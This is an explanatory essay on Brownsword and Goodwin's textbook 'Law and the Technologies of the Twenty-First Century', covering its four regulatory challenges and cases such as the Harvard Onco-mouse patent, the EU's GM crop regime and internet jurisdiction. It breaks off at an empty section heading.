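# Roger Brownsword and Morag Goodwin's "Law and the Technologies of the Twenty-First Century"

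## What the book is, how it is taught and the terms it uses

*Law and the Technologies of the Twenty-First Century* (2012) is a textbook by Roger Brownsword and Morag Goodwin about how law, and regulation more broadly, should deal with new technologies, and what follows when regulators begin to use those technologies themselves. Cambridge University Press published it in Law in Context, a series that began in 1970 for books that study law together with its social, political and economic setting. The subtitle, *Text and Materials*, is the usual label for a law book that alternates commentary with extracts from judgments, legislation and other people's scholarship. In a few pages of the opening chapter, which is typical of the book, Brownsword and Goodwin intersperse their own argument with an article of a UNESCO declaration on the human genome, a passage by the legal scholar Gerard Porter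 on the politics of a European patent directive, and remarks by the philosopher Mary Warnock.

In 2012 Brownsword was Professor of Law at King's College London and had taught in university law schools since 1968. He had written on contract, legal theory, bioethics and technology, and was a co-founding editor of the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*. Goodwin was a senior lecturer at Tilburg Law School in the Netherlands. She had worked as a field researcher at the European Roma Rights Center in Budapest and had taught law at Maastricht. The publisher advertised Brownsword as a leading scholar and Goodwin as "a scholar new to the area", which slightly understates her experience, since she had already co-edited the collection *Dimensions of Technology Regulation* in 2010.

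The seventeen chapters fall into six parts:

| Part | Chapters | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–4 | General introduction, including the regulatory environment, the four challenges and technology as a regulatory tool |
| II | 5–6 | Regulatory prudence and precaution |
| III | 7–10 | Regulatory legitimacy, including human rights and public participation |
| IV | 11–14 | Regulatory effectiveness, with separate chapters on failure by regulators, resistance by the people they regulate, and outside interference |
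| V | 15–16 | Regulatory connection, disconnection and sustainability |
| VI | 17 | Concluding overview, on the surveillance society |

Legitimacy and effectiveness get four chapters each, twice the share of prudence or connection.

### The technologies and the four challenges

Most of the examples come from information and communication technologies, biotechnologies (in humans, plants and animals), nanotechnologies, which work with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, and neurotechnologies such as brain imaging. Artificial intelligence is not on the list, but Brownsword and Goodwin thought it perfectly possible that other technologies would engage their interest "as the decades pass". They were just as cautious about which branches of law deal with technology. Biotechnology alone occupies property, patent, environmental, medical, tort, trade and human rights lawyers, and the branches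 involved keep changing. A textbook organised by technology or by branch of law would therefore have dated quickly.

The field also had no agreed starting point. Bert-Jaap Koops, one of Goodwin's co-editors on the 2010 collection, had mapped it along ten dimensions. Four describe the technology: its type, how innovative it is, where people use it and how mature it is. Three concern the type of regulation, the community's moral outlook and how much anyone knows about the technology. The other three are the researcher's discipline, question and frame of inquiry. Brownsword and Goodwin draw on this map but open with the plainer question of why the law should take an interest in technology at all. Some technologies may be dangerous, as people feared genetically modified crops and the nanoparticles in some sunscreens were. Others erode privacy, and some can do part of the law's own work. Human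 reproductive cloning, however safe the procedure, offends a widely shared sense that there are limits to acceptable innovation.

In the book's third chapter, *Four key regulatory challenges*, Brownsword and Goodwin imagine law and technology working together to improve the basic conditions of life, such as public health, security and a safe supply of food and water. Regulators who fail that project can be held to account on any of four counts. Regulatory prudence is the challenge of reducing a technology's risks to health, safety and the environment to an acceptable level. Regulatory legitimacy is the challenge of pursuing justifiable purposes by justifiable means and procedures. Regulatory effectiveness is the challenge of making an intervention achieve its purpose. Regulatory connection is the challenge of fitting regulation to a technology and keeping the fit as the technology changes.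 Brownsword and Goodwin call the loss of this fit disconnection, and regulators must then reconnect the two. A regime can do well on one count and badly on another. For example, a ban on a product may be a sensible precaution with wide public support and still achieve little because people order the product from abroad.

Brownsword arrived at this list over several years. The collection he edited with Yeung in 2008, *Regulating Technologies*, aimed for a regulatory environment that is "legitimate, effective, and sustainable". "Sustainable" there is close to what the textbook calls connection. One of the collection's questions was how law can keep pace with technology, and the 2012 chapter on disconnection has "sustainability" in its title. Brownsword's monograph of 2008, *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution*, had effectiveness, connection, legitimacy and compliance as its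 headings. In a 2009 lecture, reported that year in the Society for Computers and Law's *Regulating Technologies*, he again asked about legitimacy, effectiveness and connection, and also asked whether regulation fits with cosmopolitan ideals and values. Prudence is not a heading in any of the three.

Brownsword and Yeung had already asked in 2008 how regulators should accommodate precaution. But under their three criteria alone, a critic who thinks a regulator has underestimated a hazard must complain indirectly, perhaps by arguing that it is illegitimate to expose people to it. Treating prudence as a separate challenge lets the critic object to how the risk was handled without first settling which purposes are justifiable. It also makes legitimacy easier to see, because it isolates the objections that would remain if a technology were perfectly safe. The two challenges still overlap, because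 how much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, and people who agree on the science can disagree about it.

Compliance, which had its own heading in the monograph, seems to have become part of effectiveness, where chapter 13 covers resistance by regulatees, the textbook's word for the people and organisations whose conduct a regulator tries to steer. Brownsword also used the new list of four in an article on regulating the internet from the same year, *The shaping of our on-line worlds* (2012), which discusses prudence, legitimacy, effectiveness and connection in turn. He then added a separate section on the common worry that regulators will stifle innovation, which is not one of the four headings.

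### The regulatory environment

All four challenges test what Brownsword and Goodwin call the regulatory environment, which is wider than legislation. It consists of all the signals, legal and non-legal, by which someone means to affect how people behave in some setting. A speed bump is therefore part of it, but ice on a road is not, because nobody put the ice there to slow drivers down. Brownsword and Goodwin use the idea to deal with an old puzzle in the study of law, the gap between the law in the books and the law in action. Statutes and judgments are one set of signals among many, and people are often responding to much stronger ones from their peers. If most drivers on a road go ten miles an hour over the limit, for example, a newcomer learns from the traffic how fast to drive.

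Brownsword and Goodwin call this way of looking at law "contextual". They also call their approach "cosmopolitan", because national, regional and international rules may all apply to the same conduct. It is "nested" because they place each technology's particular problems within the general problem of regulating technology, and place that problem within a general account of regulation.

A regulatory modality is a kind of instrument for steering conduct, such as law, social pressure or technical design. Brownsword's example in the 2009 lecture was the seat belt. Friends and passengers can disapprove of a driver who leaves it undone, Parliament can make him liable to a penalty, or the manufacturer can build a car that will not move until he buckles up. All three serve the same purpose, but the driver experiences them differently. As SCL reported the lecture, a signal may indicate what is right,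 what is in a person's own interest, or what is possible. Disapproval works mostly on the driver's sense of what is right, or on embarrassment, and a fine works mostly on self-interest. Both are normative signals, because they concern what the driver ought to do and leave him free to ignore them. The immobilised car is a non-normative signal, because it changes what he can do.

A signal can be normative even if it is electronic. Brownsword's later book, *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), gives the example of a roadside sign that flashes at speeding vehicles. The sign signals that drivers ought to slow down, but they can ignore it. A seat-belt alarm is normative in the same way, unlike the car that will not start.

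The seat-belt example also introduces a distinction used throughout the textbook. A technology is a regulatory target when regulators regulate it, as with genetically modified crops, and a regulatory tool when they use it to regulate people, as when the police use surveillance cameras to enforce the criminal law. Many technologies are both. The book's main example is DNA profiling, which helps the police identify offenders but also requires someone to decide whose profiles the police may keep, the issue disputed in *Marper*. Brownsword and Goodwin say that such tools mostly support legal rules at present, but might become "front-line regulatory instruments" as they grow more sophisticated. They consider legitimacy and effectiveness the most urgent questions about technology used in this way.

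### UK Biobank, eBay and Wikipedia

In the second chapter, *The regulatory environment*, Brownsword and Goodwin argue that law plays a fairly low-key role in UK Biobank, eBay and Wikipedia, where informal community norms do much to shape how people behave. UK Biobank is a research store of health information and biological samples from about half a million volunteers. eBay is an online marketplace where strangers trade and then rate each other. Wikipedia is an encyclopaedia that volunteers write, correct and largely police themselves. More broadly, they argue that it is unrealistic to expect law to create the right conditions for new technologies by itself. Its power to channel conduct is limited, and it needs "some cultural assistance".

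The examples may be unusually favourable to that claim. People join all three by choice, and most of those who stay have an interest in keeping them in good order. A seller wants the next sale, for example, and an editor wants the article to survive. Community norms would be harder to rely on where the people who bear the risk never joined anything, such as residents downwind of a field trial. The law also still applies, even when it is low-key. Fraud on eBay is a crime whatever the ratings show, and a research biobank has duties of confidentiality. The chapter's reading list includes work on whether UK Biobank is legally obliged to tell participants about individual findings, which a shared research ethos may not settle. These objections don't affect the more modest point that someone who read only the statutes would misunderstand how any of the three works.

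### Types and generations of environment

The contrast between statute and community norm also underlies the same chapter's distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 regulatory environments, which Sethi (2012) records in a review titled *Law and Technologies of the Twenty-First Century*. The definitions here come from Brownsword's 2019 book. A Type 1 environment is top-down and has a significant element of "hard" law, meaning formal and binding rules. Regulators, often governments or other public agencies, issue the norms, and it is clear who is regulating whom. A Type 2 environment is bottom-up and has less hard law. The norms are more informal and develop among the participants, so the distinction between regulator and regulatee is less clear.

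Brownsword illustrates Type 2 with the Dutch city of Drachten, which removed its traffic signs, parking meters and parking spaces as an experiment. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians responded by behaving more responsibly and communicating with each other. He calls the distinction crude and says it leaves a good deal out. A government may set a target and let firms decide how to meet it, or may enlist internet service providers to act on its behalf, and neither arrangement is purely top-down or bottom-up. On these definitions, Wikipedia is near the Type 2 end. eBay is more mixed, because its users rate each other under terms the company wrote.

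Besides separating Type 1 from Type 2 by where the signals come from, Brownsword and Goodwin classify regulatory environments by the kind of signal. They describe three generations, which in Sethi's summary "result in a movement from normative to non-normative signals". Normative signals concern what people ought to do, and non-normative signals determine what they can do. In the seat belt example, the movement is from disapproval and fines to a car that will not start. The two classifications are independent, so a non-normative signal can come from a government that requires immobilisers in every new car or from a golf club that fits its own carts with a device that stops them on the greens.

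### In the classroom

The book developed alongside a course of the same title, which Brownsword was teaching in 2012 at both King's College London and Singapore Management University. General questions about prudence or connection apply across two legal systems more easily than a survey of British statutes would, and the cosmopolitan approach makes sense for the same reason.

Therese Murphy (2013), who reviewed the book for the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, thought it could be the core of a specialist module. She also thought its clear, well-signposted structure would let teachers dip into it for a human rights course, or for general "Introduction to Law" courses, for which, in her experience, stimulating and accessible material on big questions is hard to find. She would also recommend it to colleagues who are not lawyers. These remarks appear on the publisher's page for the book,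 which is unlikely to include any reservations she had.

Sethi, then a research fellow and doctoral candidate at Edinburgh, was also favourable, and praised the book for balancing the promise of new technologies against their perils. Sethi's complaint was that placing judgments and legal provisions inside the chapters tends to break up the flow, and that an annex might have been a better place for them. Chapter 4, for example, includes the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Marper*. The objection is fair for a reader who wants to follow the argument from start to finish, but it has less force for a seminar, where students may be there to read the judgment and use the commentary to help them understand it.

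Others have had the same trouble with the genre. Ronald Leenes, who had edited the 2010 collection with Goodwin and Koops, redesigned a Tilburg course on technology regulation around academic papers in 2022. His students objected that the reading was too long and too difficult, so he wrote a textbook, *Regulating the new* (2026). In its preface he says that the field offers few models. He singles out one text-and-materials book as good, Bronwen Morgan and Karen Yeung's *An Introduction to Law and Regulation* (2007), although its quotations are longer than he would like and it contains little about technology. Surprisingly, he does not mention Brownsword and Goodwin's book there, even though it is entirely about technology and Goodwin had been his colleague. This suggests that their book had not become the obvious model, although one preface is weak evidence of how widely teachers still use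 it.

Newer textbooks can draw on more than a decade of further material. The second edition of Morgan and Yeung's book, *An Introduction to Law and Regulation* (2024), is by Yeung and Ranchordás and is also in the Law in Context series. It has sections on the platform economy, regulation by software algorithms, automated enforcement and regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators let firms test new products under supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed. It also sorts modalities more finely than the seat-belt example does, into command, competition, consensus, communication and design.

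Leenes writes about image generators trained on artists' work and about self-driving vehicles, for which the European Union adopted type-approval rules in 2022. ChatGPT appeared while he was writing and changed both his examples and his teaching. Because take-home exams now tempted students to use it, he moved part of the assessment to a board-and-card game in which teams of five students play the European Commission and design a response to an innovation under time pressure. He is more sceptical than most of the reflex to legislate whenever something new appears. He repeatedly asks whether existing law could have coped, a question close to the one Brownsword and Goodwin asked under the heading of regulatory connection.

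## Judging risk and legitimacy

### The Harvard Onco-mouse

The book's first case is a patent application for a mouse. Harvard researchers had inserted an oncogene, a gene that can cause cancer, into mouse embryos to produce a test animal for cancer research. The application met little resistance in the United States, where the Supreme Court had already allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980). The majority in that case laid the basis for a liberal approach, under which a living thing could be patented if it was innovative and useful.

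Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention excludes inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to morality or *ordre public*, roughly the basic order and safety of society. Patent lawyers had paid the article little attention, and the examiners at the European Patent Office in Munich overlooked it when they considered Harvard's application to patent a mouse. They rejected the application because Harvard had not disclosed enough about how the invention worked, and because the Convention excludes "animal varieties". An appeal board later recognised that morality was central to the case. Brownsword and Goodwin recall that students from the nearby Max Planck Institute demonstrated outside the building against "patents on life", some of them dressed as white mice.

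At a symposium on the affair, Mary Warnock suggested that Europeans first ask whether the possible harms of a practice outweigh its promised benefits. If the benefits are greater, they should then ask whether the practice still so outrages their sense of justice, rights or human decency that the law should prohibit it whatever the advantages. Brownsword and Goodwin adopt both questions in that order, and a technology must pass both tests.

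When the examiners reconsidered the mouse, they only weighed benefits against harms. They set better cancer research, perhaps better treatments, and some reduction in the number of mice laboratories would need against pain that was certain for a limited number of animals, particularly the females. They concluded that a patent would not be immoral. Brownsword and Goodwin comment drily that it is never entirely clear how utilitarians do their sums.

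Warnock's question about decency would instead have required the examiners to ask whether it is decent to create an animal so that it will fall ill. Someone who thinks it is not will be unmoved by the number of cancer patients. One reply is that refusing a patent only denies Harvard a monopoly and doesn't stop anyone from making the mouse. Someone who thinks the research indecent should want it banned, and patent law is a poor substitute for a ban.

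The dispute went on until 2004, and its outcome shows that weighing harm against benefit can narrow a claim as well as approve it. In the European Patent Office's *T 0315/03 (Transgenic animals/HARVARD) of 06.07.2004* (2005), a board of appeal refused Harvard's claims to rodents in general but upheld them for mice. By then a more specific rule required the board to consider animal suffering, medical benefit and whether suffering and benefit corresponded in the animals concerned. xepc.eu's *CLR I B 2.2.2.A Difference from test under Rule 28(d) EPC* summarises the board's reasoning that the patent disclosed likely suffering for rodents as a class, but no likely medical benefit across that class.

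### Risks to health and safety

For most technologies, much of the weighing concerns human health and the environment, which are the subject of regulatory prudence. In the book's fifth chapter, *Regulatory prudence I*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) say there is "nothing noble" about such concerns, since people want to avoid poisoning or injury for their own sake. But almost everyone wants this, so a regulator who acts on it doesn't have to take sides between rival moral outlooks.

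People can protect themselves from some risks, but regulators have to protect them from the rest. Someone who distrusts tumble-dryers can hang the washing out, and someone who distrusts GM food can read the labels, provided the law makes manufacturers label honestly. An employee has much less choice about the machines at work, and nobody who travels can avoid traffic.

The legal scholar Susan Brenner, reviewing two centuries of technology, suggested that regulators have tended to focus on two kinds of harmful use: defective implementation and intentional misuse. Design standards deal with defects such as a car's faulty brakes, and criminal law deals with misuse, such as a driver deliberately running someone down. The split works less well for a product, such as a crop or a nanoparticle in a sunscreen, that does what its maker intended and is used carefully, but turns out years later to be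 harmful. Nobody knew enough to call it defective when it went on sale.

### Precaution and Pascal's Wager

The book has a chapter on how to act before that knowledge exists, but the argument discussed here comes from separate work by Brownsword and the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld. In *Complex Technology, Complex Calculations*, Beyleveld and Brownsword (2009) begin by agreeing with critics of the precautionary principle. One version of the principle, from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, allows regulators to restrict otherwise legitimate business if there is a risk of environmental damage, even if scientists have not yet demonstrated that risk. It doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, how serious the hazard must be, or whether the response should be a ban or only monitoring. It also ignores what people give up when regulators take precautions.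 Beyleveld and Brownsword accept the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks of their own. A regulator who holds back a medicine for more tests may spare some patients its side effects while others die without it.

Waiting for proof is no better as a general policy, because some damage is irreversible by the time the proof arrives. Beyleveld and Brownsword therefore look for a sounder form of precaution, starting from Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that nobody can know whether God exists, but that it is rational to believe because a person who wrongly disbelieves is damned and loses everything, while a person who wrongly believes loses nothing. Beyleveld and Brownsword think the argument fails because people cannot choose what to believe, and because the threat of damnation depends on whether the biblical God exists, which is itself in doubt. For all anyone knows,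 there is a different god who damns those who believe in the biblical one.

They fix this by using a moral rule to define the loss instead. Suppose A accepts an absolute duty never to treat another agent, meaning a being that acts for ends of its own, merely as a means. A cannot prove that B, who behaves like an agent, really is one. If A wrongly treats B as an agent, A loses little, but if A wrongly treats B as a thing, A has broken an absolute rule, so A must treat B as an agent. The doubt is only about B, and the rule holds whatever B turns out to be. They generalise this into a limiting principle that one must not do something that risks a categorically prohibited result if not doing it carries no such risk, even if nobody can know whether the risk is real. The only proviso is that it must be possible to refrain.

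Hardly any regulatory decision is that clear-cut, so Brownsword and Goodwin add a proportionate version, in which a restriction needs less evidence as the harm from acting grows relative to the harm from refraining. Criminal trials already work this way. Convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, so a reasonable doubt is enough to acquit. Under the limiting principle, any conceivable doubt would be enough, and courts could convict almost nobody. Brownsword and Goodwin do think the limiting principle gives a powerful argument against the death penalty, for anyone who holds that executing an innocent person is absolutely wrong.

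In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword later offered regulators a simpler rule for "extreme uncertainty", in which experts can say only that the probability of harm is between zero and one. Cost-benefit analysis needs at least a rough probability. Without one, they argue, regulators should compare the two mistakes they might make and avoid the less acceptable one. Their example is the Icelandic ash cloud of 2010, supposing that nobody knew anything about the dangers of ash to aircraft. Grounding flights needlessly would inconvenience many travellers, but allowing them wrongly would kill people, so the regulator should ground them.

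The rule does not always favour restriction. In another of their examples, experts put the chance of a €10,000 benefit between 30% and 70%, and the chance of a €20,000 loss between 5% and 20%, but don't know where in those ranges the true figures are. The expected benefit is then €3,000 to €7,000 and the expected loss €1,000 to €4,000. The cautious choice is to go ahead, because an optimist who goes ahead and is wrong stands to lose €4,000, whereas a pessimist who holds back and is wrong gives up €7,000.

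The problem with Pascal's argument can return here, though. If the mere possibility of disaster counts against a technology, it should also count against a ban. Suddenly ending fossil fuel use, for example, might conceivably lead to economic collapse and war. When either choice could lead to catastrophe, regulators can't use the rule to decide until they have evidence about which catastrophe is more likely, and then the uncertainty is no longer extreme. Beyleveld and Brownsword concede that the rule may apply directly on relatively few occasions. It is probably more useful as a way to make regulators say which mistake they think is worse.

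### Boundary markers and the three ethics

Warnock's question about decency remains even when the level of risk is acceptable. In *A look at procedural legitimacy*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) use the term "boundary markers" for values that limit which regulatory outcomes are acceptable, such as human rights, human dignity or respect for the environment. These limits are the substantive part of legitimacy because they concern what regulators may decide.

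The 1998 European directive on biotechnological inventions bars patents on processes for cloning human beings, on processes for changing the human germ line (changes that children would inherit), and on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos. These exclusions are absolute. The directive also bars patents on modified animals that are likely to suffer without any substantial medical benefit, which requires weighing the suffering against the benefit. This exclusion is the source of the rule that the European Patent Office's appeal board applied to Harvard's mouse in 2004. The preamble adds that the list is not exhaustive and that processes which offend against human dignity are also unpatentable.

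That addition decided a case in 2024. The University of Minnesota had applied to patent pigs with human blood and blood vessels, as a source of tissue for transplants. According to the European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.04 of 4 September 2024* (2024), the examiners had weighed animal suffering against medical benefit and found in favour of the invention, but had still refused the patent on ethical grounds. The university appealed and lost. The European Patent Office's *Abstract on Article 053 EPC for the decision T1553/22 of 04.09.2024* explains that the board was concerned that human cells might integrate into the pig's brain or develop into its germ cells, and result in an animal with human or human-like capabilities. In the board's view, risks cannot be weighed against benefits when an invention offends against dignity in this way.

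The university had objected that this was speculation, and cited experiments in which donor cells did not turn up in the brain or germ cells. The board did not require proof that they would. It was enough that the claims did not exclude animals with donor cells in those places, and that nobody had ruled such animals out. This looks like precautionary reasoning applied to a boundary marker instead of a health risk, and it is open to the same complaint, that a real benefit has been given up because of a mere possibility.

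Whether people find the complaint persuasive depends on their ethics. Brownsword (2009), in *Human Dignity, Ethical Pluralism, and the Regulation of Modern Biotechnologies*, argues that it is hard to agree on limits because three ethics compete, and that human rights will not necessarily prevail. Brownsword (2022), in *Between Rocks and Hard Places*, draws them as the corners of a triangle. Utilitarians want to promote some good, such as welfare. Supporters of human rights want to protect the choices and interests of individuals. Dignitarians think people have duties not to compromise human dignity, and that neither good consequences nor informed consent can excuse a breach. A utilitarian would probably have approved the pigs, and someone concerned with rights might have asked only whether the people who supplied the cells had consented, but a dignitarian would object to the animal itself.

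Utilitarians, human rights advocates and dignitarians sometimes agree, as they did in opposing human reproductive cloning after Dolly the sheep was born. More often they disagree, but their shared vocabulary makes this hard to see. Brownsword finds dignitarian ideas in documents that are ostensibly about human rights, such as the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. Two people can therefore support the same boundary marker in the same words and disagree about what it forbids.

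### Who decides, and how

Procedural legitimacy concerns who decides where the markers go and how they decide. In Brownsword and Goodwin's view, regulators who respect every substantive limit can still act illegitimately if their procedure is unacceptable. They suggest that public participation has become a key requirement of an acceptable procedure.

The history of the patent directive supports them. The European Commission first proposed it as a trade measure to harmonise rules across the single market. Members of the European Parliament saw an ethical question about ownership of the human genome, and the proposal failed. The Commission succeeded only with a version that conceded moral limits. The slogan "no patents on life" had helped opponents, but their complaints ranged from animal welfare and the interests of farmers to the fear that patents would obstruct research. Some opponents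 could have accepted a patent on better terms, while others objected to any patent.

Participation had a narrower meaning in the Onco-mouse case, where opponents had a right to argue against the patent but the board did not decide by how many people objected. The groups that formally opposed the patent included anti-vivisectionists, Green politicians from Bavaria and a Protestant church association from Cologne. The board required evidence for every argument and gave opinion polls "very limited value". It also found that no single definition of morality, economic or religious, was an accepted standard in European culture.

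More participation would probably not have settled the matter. Brownsword (2010), in *Regulating the Life Sciences, Pluralism, and the Limits of Deliberative Democracy*, thinks public deliberation suits communities whose members differ over their own interests, or who share basic values but interpret them differently. He is less sure it can work where the basic values themselves are in dispute, which he calls open ethical pluralism. A person who believes that human-pig chimeras violate human dignity has no reason to change his mind because a well-run citizens' panel approved them. Brownsword says that in the hardest cases regulators must finally appeal to a shared aspiration to build a moral community. That may not help much, since the two sides disagree about what a moral community would allow.

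His 2022 article is more practical. Legislators can promise to review a controversial law, or give it an expiry date. They can exempt conscientious objectors, or leave the matter to smaller political units so that the law in each place is closer to local opinion. He admits that none of this guarantees agreement, and that a compromise may annoy everybody. Still, the objection does not refute the textbook's claim, because Brownsword and Goodwin call participation a requirement without promising that it will produce consensus. Regulators who exclude the public give the losing side a grievance about the process, even if participation would not have removed its grievance about the decision.

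### GM crops in the European Union

The failure of the European regime for GM crops involved all of these problems. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) open their discussion of legitimacy with this case in *The legitimacy of the regulatory environment*. Under Directive 90/220, adopted in 1990, member states and Community institutions shared the work of assessing risks and authorising products for the whole Union. They licensed eighteen GM crops, by Brownsword and Goodwin's count, and approved thousands of field trials. A board of appeal also found no clear moral objection to patenting herbicide-resistant plants.

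By the late 1990s public protest was strong. Member states refused to license new products, and some used the directive's safeguard clause to keep out products that the Council of Ministers had already authorised. By 1999 all new commercial approvals had stopped.

This looked like a failure of prudence, because governments defended the halt as precaution. But the safeguard clause covered only risks to health and the environment, so a government with other reasons had to present them as doubts about safety. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, and Beyleveld and Brownsword's 2009 paper uses the dispute to show how little the science could settle. American regulators judged the end product, and applied strict rules only if it was not substantially equivalent to a conventional crop. European regulators focused on the process, because they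 thought genetic engineering might bring risks of its own. Each side regarded its approach as sound science. In 2006 the WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed individual approvals. It also ruled against the safeguard measures of six member states, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe.

Beyleveld and Brownsword did not think the EU's caution looked disproportionate, but they suspected that caution was not its only motive. Some Europeans believed that modifying crops was wrong in itself. Beyleveld and Brownsword thought that a government acting for that reason should say so, and that passing it off as scientific doubt was an abuse of precaution. They also argued that people who call for a ban on precautionary grounds almost certainly assume that GM crops are unnecessary. On that assumption, it is quite rational to refuse even a speculative risk. But no field trial can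 test the assumption, because it is a judgement about which benefits are worth having.

If further trials had shown the crops to be perfectly safe, shoppers who feared for their health might have accepted them. People who thought the crops unnatural or pointless, or who objected to how the decisions had been made, would have had no reason to change their minds. If there were many such people, the main failure was one of legitimacy, and Brownsword and Goodwin's choice of opening example suggests that they thought so too. The record of approvals and refusals can't show how many there were. Regulators also couldn't have separated risk from legitimacy by leaving safety to the scientists, because the decision to examine the process as well as the product already reflected a view of what was worth worrying about.

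The EU resumed approving GM crops in 2004 under new legislation. Since 2015, member states can ban the cultivation of an authorised crop on their territory for reasons other than safety, such as land use or socio-economic effects, so a government that dislikes GM crops no longer has to claim that the science is in doubt.

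## Why regulation fails and how it falls behind technology

Regulation can fail to change what people do even after a regulator has set an acceptable level of risk and settled the argument over values. Brownsword and Goodwin treat this as a failure of regulatory effectiveness and look for its causes in regulators, regulatees, and outside interference. A measure that works at first may also stop working once the technology changes, which they treat separately as a problem of regulatory connection.

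### Regulators, regulatees and outsiders

In *Regulatory effectiveness II*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) begin with the regulators. Stuart Biegel, who wrote guidelines for regulating cyberspace, had stressed that regulators should be smart. Brownsword and Goodwin add that regulators should act with integrity, and describe some who are corrupt, captured or incompetent. A corrupt regulator takes bribes. A captured one has come to share the outlook of the industry it supervises, possibly without being paid. Brownsword and Goodwin understand incompetence broadly, so even an honest, independent regulator can be incompetent if it doesn't know enough to do its job. With new technologies, it is hard to avoid both capture and incompetence, because most of the people who understand a new product may work for the companies that make it. A regulator learns little without their help, but may come to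 see the product as they do if it relies on them.

As SCL reported, regulatees can resist a rule even when its objectives are known and clearly stated. Brownsword's example in his 2009 lecture was peer-to-peer file-sharing, in which people copied music and films directly from each other's computers. Better drafting would not have helped, because the users disagreed with the objective.

In *Regulatory effectiveness IV*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) explain that outsiders or events may frustrate regulation even when regulators are competent and those they regulate are willing to comply. In regulatory arbitrage, a company moves some of its business to a country whose rules suit it better, as companies have long done to reduce tax. Natural disasters are an equally old problem. The internet has made interference by third parties much more prominent, and the 2009 lecture gave the example of spam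 sent to people in the EU from outside it.

These causes can combine, as when an attempt to overcome resistance risks encouraging arbitrage. A House of Lords committee reported in 2010 on nanotechnology in food. According to Hansard's *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010), its chairman, Lord Krebs, told the House that companies were reluctant to discuss their work, apparently because they feared a repeat of the GM controversy. The committee recommended a confidential database of their research, with compulsory participation because voluntary schemes had failed. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the Lord's Science & Technology Select Committee Report into Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010), the Food Standards Agency warned that compulsion might lead companies to do the research in other countries.

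### Data protection and nanomaterials

Brownsword and Goodwin test their account of regulatory failure on two cases. One is data protection, where regulators created a dedicated regime for the information society. Brownsword and Goodwin think this regime arguably failed because its purpose was unclear and the technology was changing rapidly. The declared aims of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which was still in force when they wrote, were to protect people's privacy and to let personal data move freely between member states. These aims conflict whenever a company finds a profitable new use for data that people gave it for some other reason. The directive was also written when the typical holder of personal data was an organisation with a database. Fifteen years later, hundreds of millions of people were posting information about each other on social networks.

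The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018, and the problem has returned. In *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, G'sell (2025) finds that the GDPR's core provisions on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult, if not impossible, to apply to generative AI. For example, a company can delete a customer's record, but a language model has no separate record of each person in its training data. Whether the right to erasure can be extended to language models depends on the purpose of the right. A filter on the model's answers might be enough if the purpose is to stop others from finding out a fact, but the company may have to retrain the model if the purpose is to end its possession of the data. Stating the purposes of legal rules more clearly would therefore help regulators adapt to changes they did not foresee.

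The complaint about nanomaterials is that regulators did not adjust existing health, safety and environmental rules in a way that both dealt with the new materials and recognised their promise. The food inquiry supports much of this. The committee asked whether the existing regime ensured proper scrutiny of food containing nanoparticles, and answered "in principle yes; in practice not clear". It could not establish how much of this food there was. An American database listed 84 food-related products on sale worldwide, while the British industry body knew of only two uses on the UK market.

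By then legislators had begun to act. A European rule in force from January 2010 required a new or amended approval for any food additive whose particle size had changed, for example through nanotechnology. Research was further behind. Another member of the committee, the Earl of Selborne, told the House that in 2004 two British academies had recommended a dedicated centre to study nanoparticle toxicity. The government instead waited for researchers to apply for grants, and few studied what happens when people eat the particles. The committee found only one British group working on the gut. A law that requires a safety assessment achieves little when nobody knows how to carry one out, so rewriting the rules sooner would have solved only part of the problem.

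### Can territorial law govern the internet?

Brownsword and Goodwin devote much of their discussion of outside interference to cyberspace, and begin with an early argument that territorial law could not govern it. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argue that territorial law depends on four links between a place and what people do there. A government has power over the people on its territory, and their actions mostly affect others nearby. The people affected have the best claim to make the rules, and travellers crossing a border can tell that different rules apply on the other side. Johnson and Post think all four links break online, where a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does, and a visitor may not know where either is.

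Johnson and Post expected governments that tried to restore control to fail, because there was too much traffic to inspect and a determined user could appear to be somewhere else. They also thought the attempt would lead to absurd results. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on foreign websites that Minnesotans could visit. By the same reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies' websites, and every site would have to obey every country's laws. They preferred to treat cyberspace as a separate place whose users make the rules. Governments would defer to those rules, much as they let churches and clubs govern their members, unless the vital interests of outsiders were at stake.

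In *Who Controls the Internet?*, which is on the chapter's reading list, Goldsmith and Wu (2006) reply that governments still control what happens online because they can coerce intermediaries on their own territory. In their best-known case, a French judge ordered Yahoo to use technology that identifies users' locations to block French access to Nazi material. Yahoo instead removed the material for everyone, so Americans lost access to items they could lawfully buy. French law prevailed, but Movius (2007), in a review of Goldsmith and Wu's book, points out that the technology did not enforce the border, because Yahoo bypassed the technology. The case therefore supports Goldsmith and Wu's argument about government power, but it also supports Johnson and Post's argument about legitimacy, since a French court had in effect decided what Americans could see.

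Brownsword and Goodwin use eBay to show how much informal norms can do, but Goldsmith and Wu write that eBay's self-governing community relied on the American government to deal with fraud and enforce contracts. They also write of China's censorship that controls "need not be perfect to be effective". Movius objects that the people who get round the controls matter too. Both points can be true, because controls that most people don't bother to get round change what most people read, even if dissidents can still evade them.

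Events since 1996 mostly support Goldsmith and Wu's view that states can enforce their laws online. The EU, for instance, now fines American platforms under its own laws. The argument is strongest for companies with staff or assets in the country enforcing the law. A spammer abroad may have neither, and regulators then have to rely on email providers to filter the messages.

### When is a "regulatory void" real?

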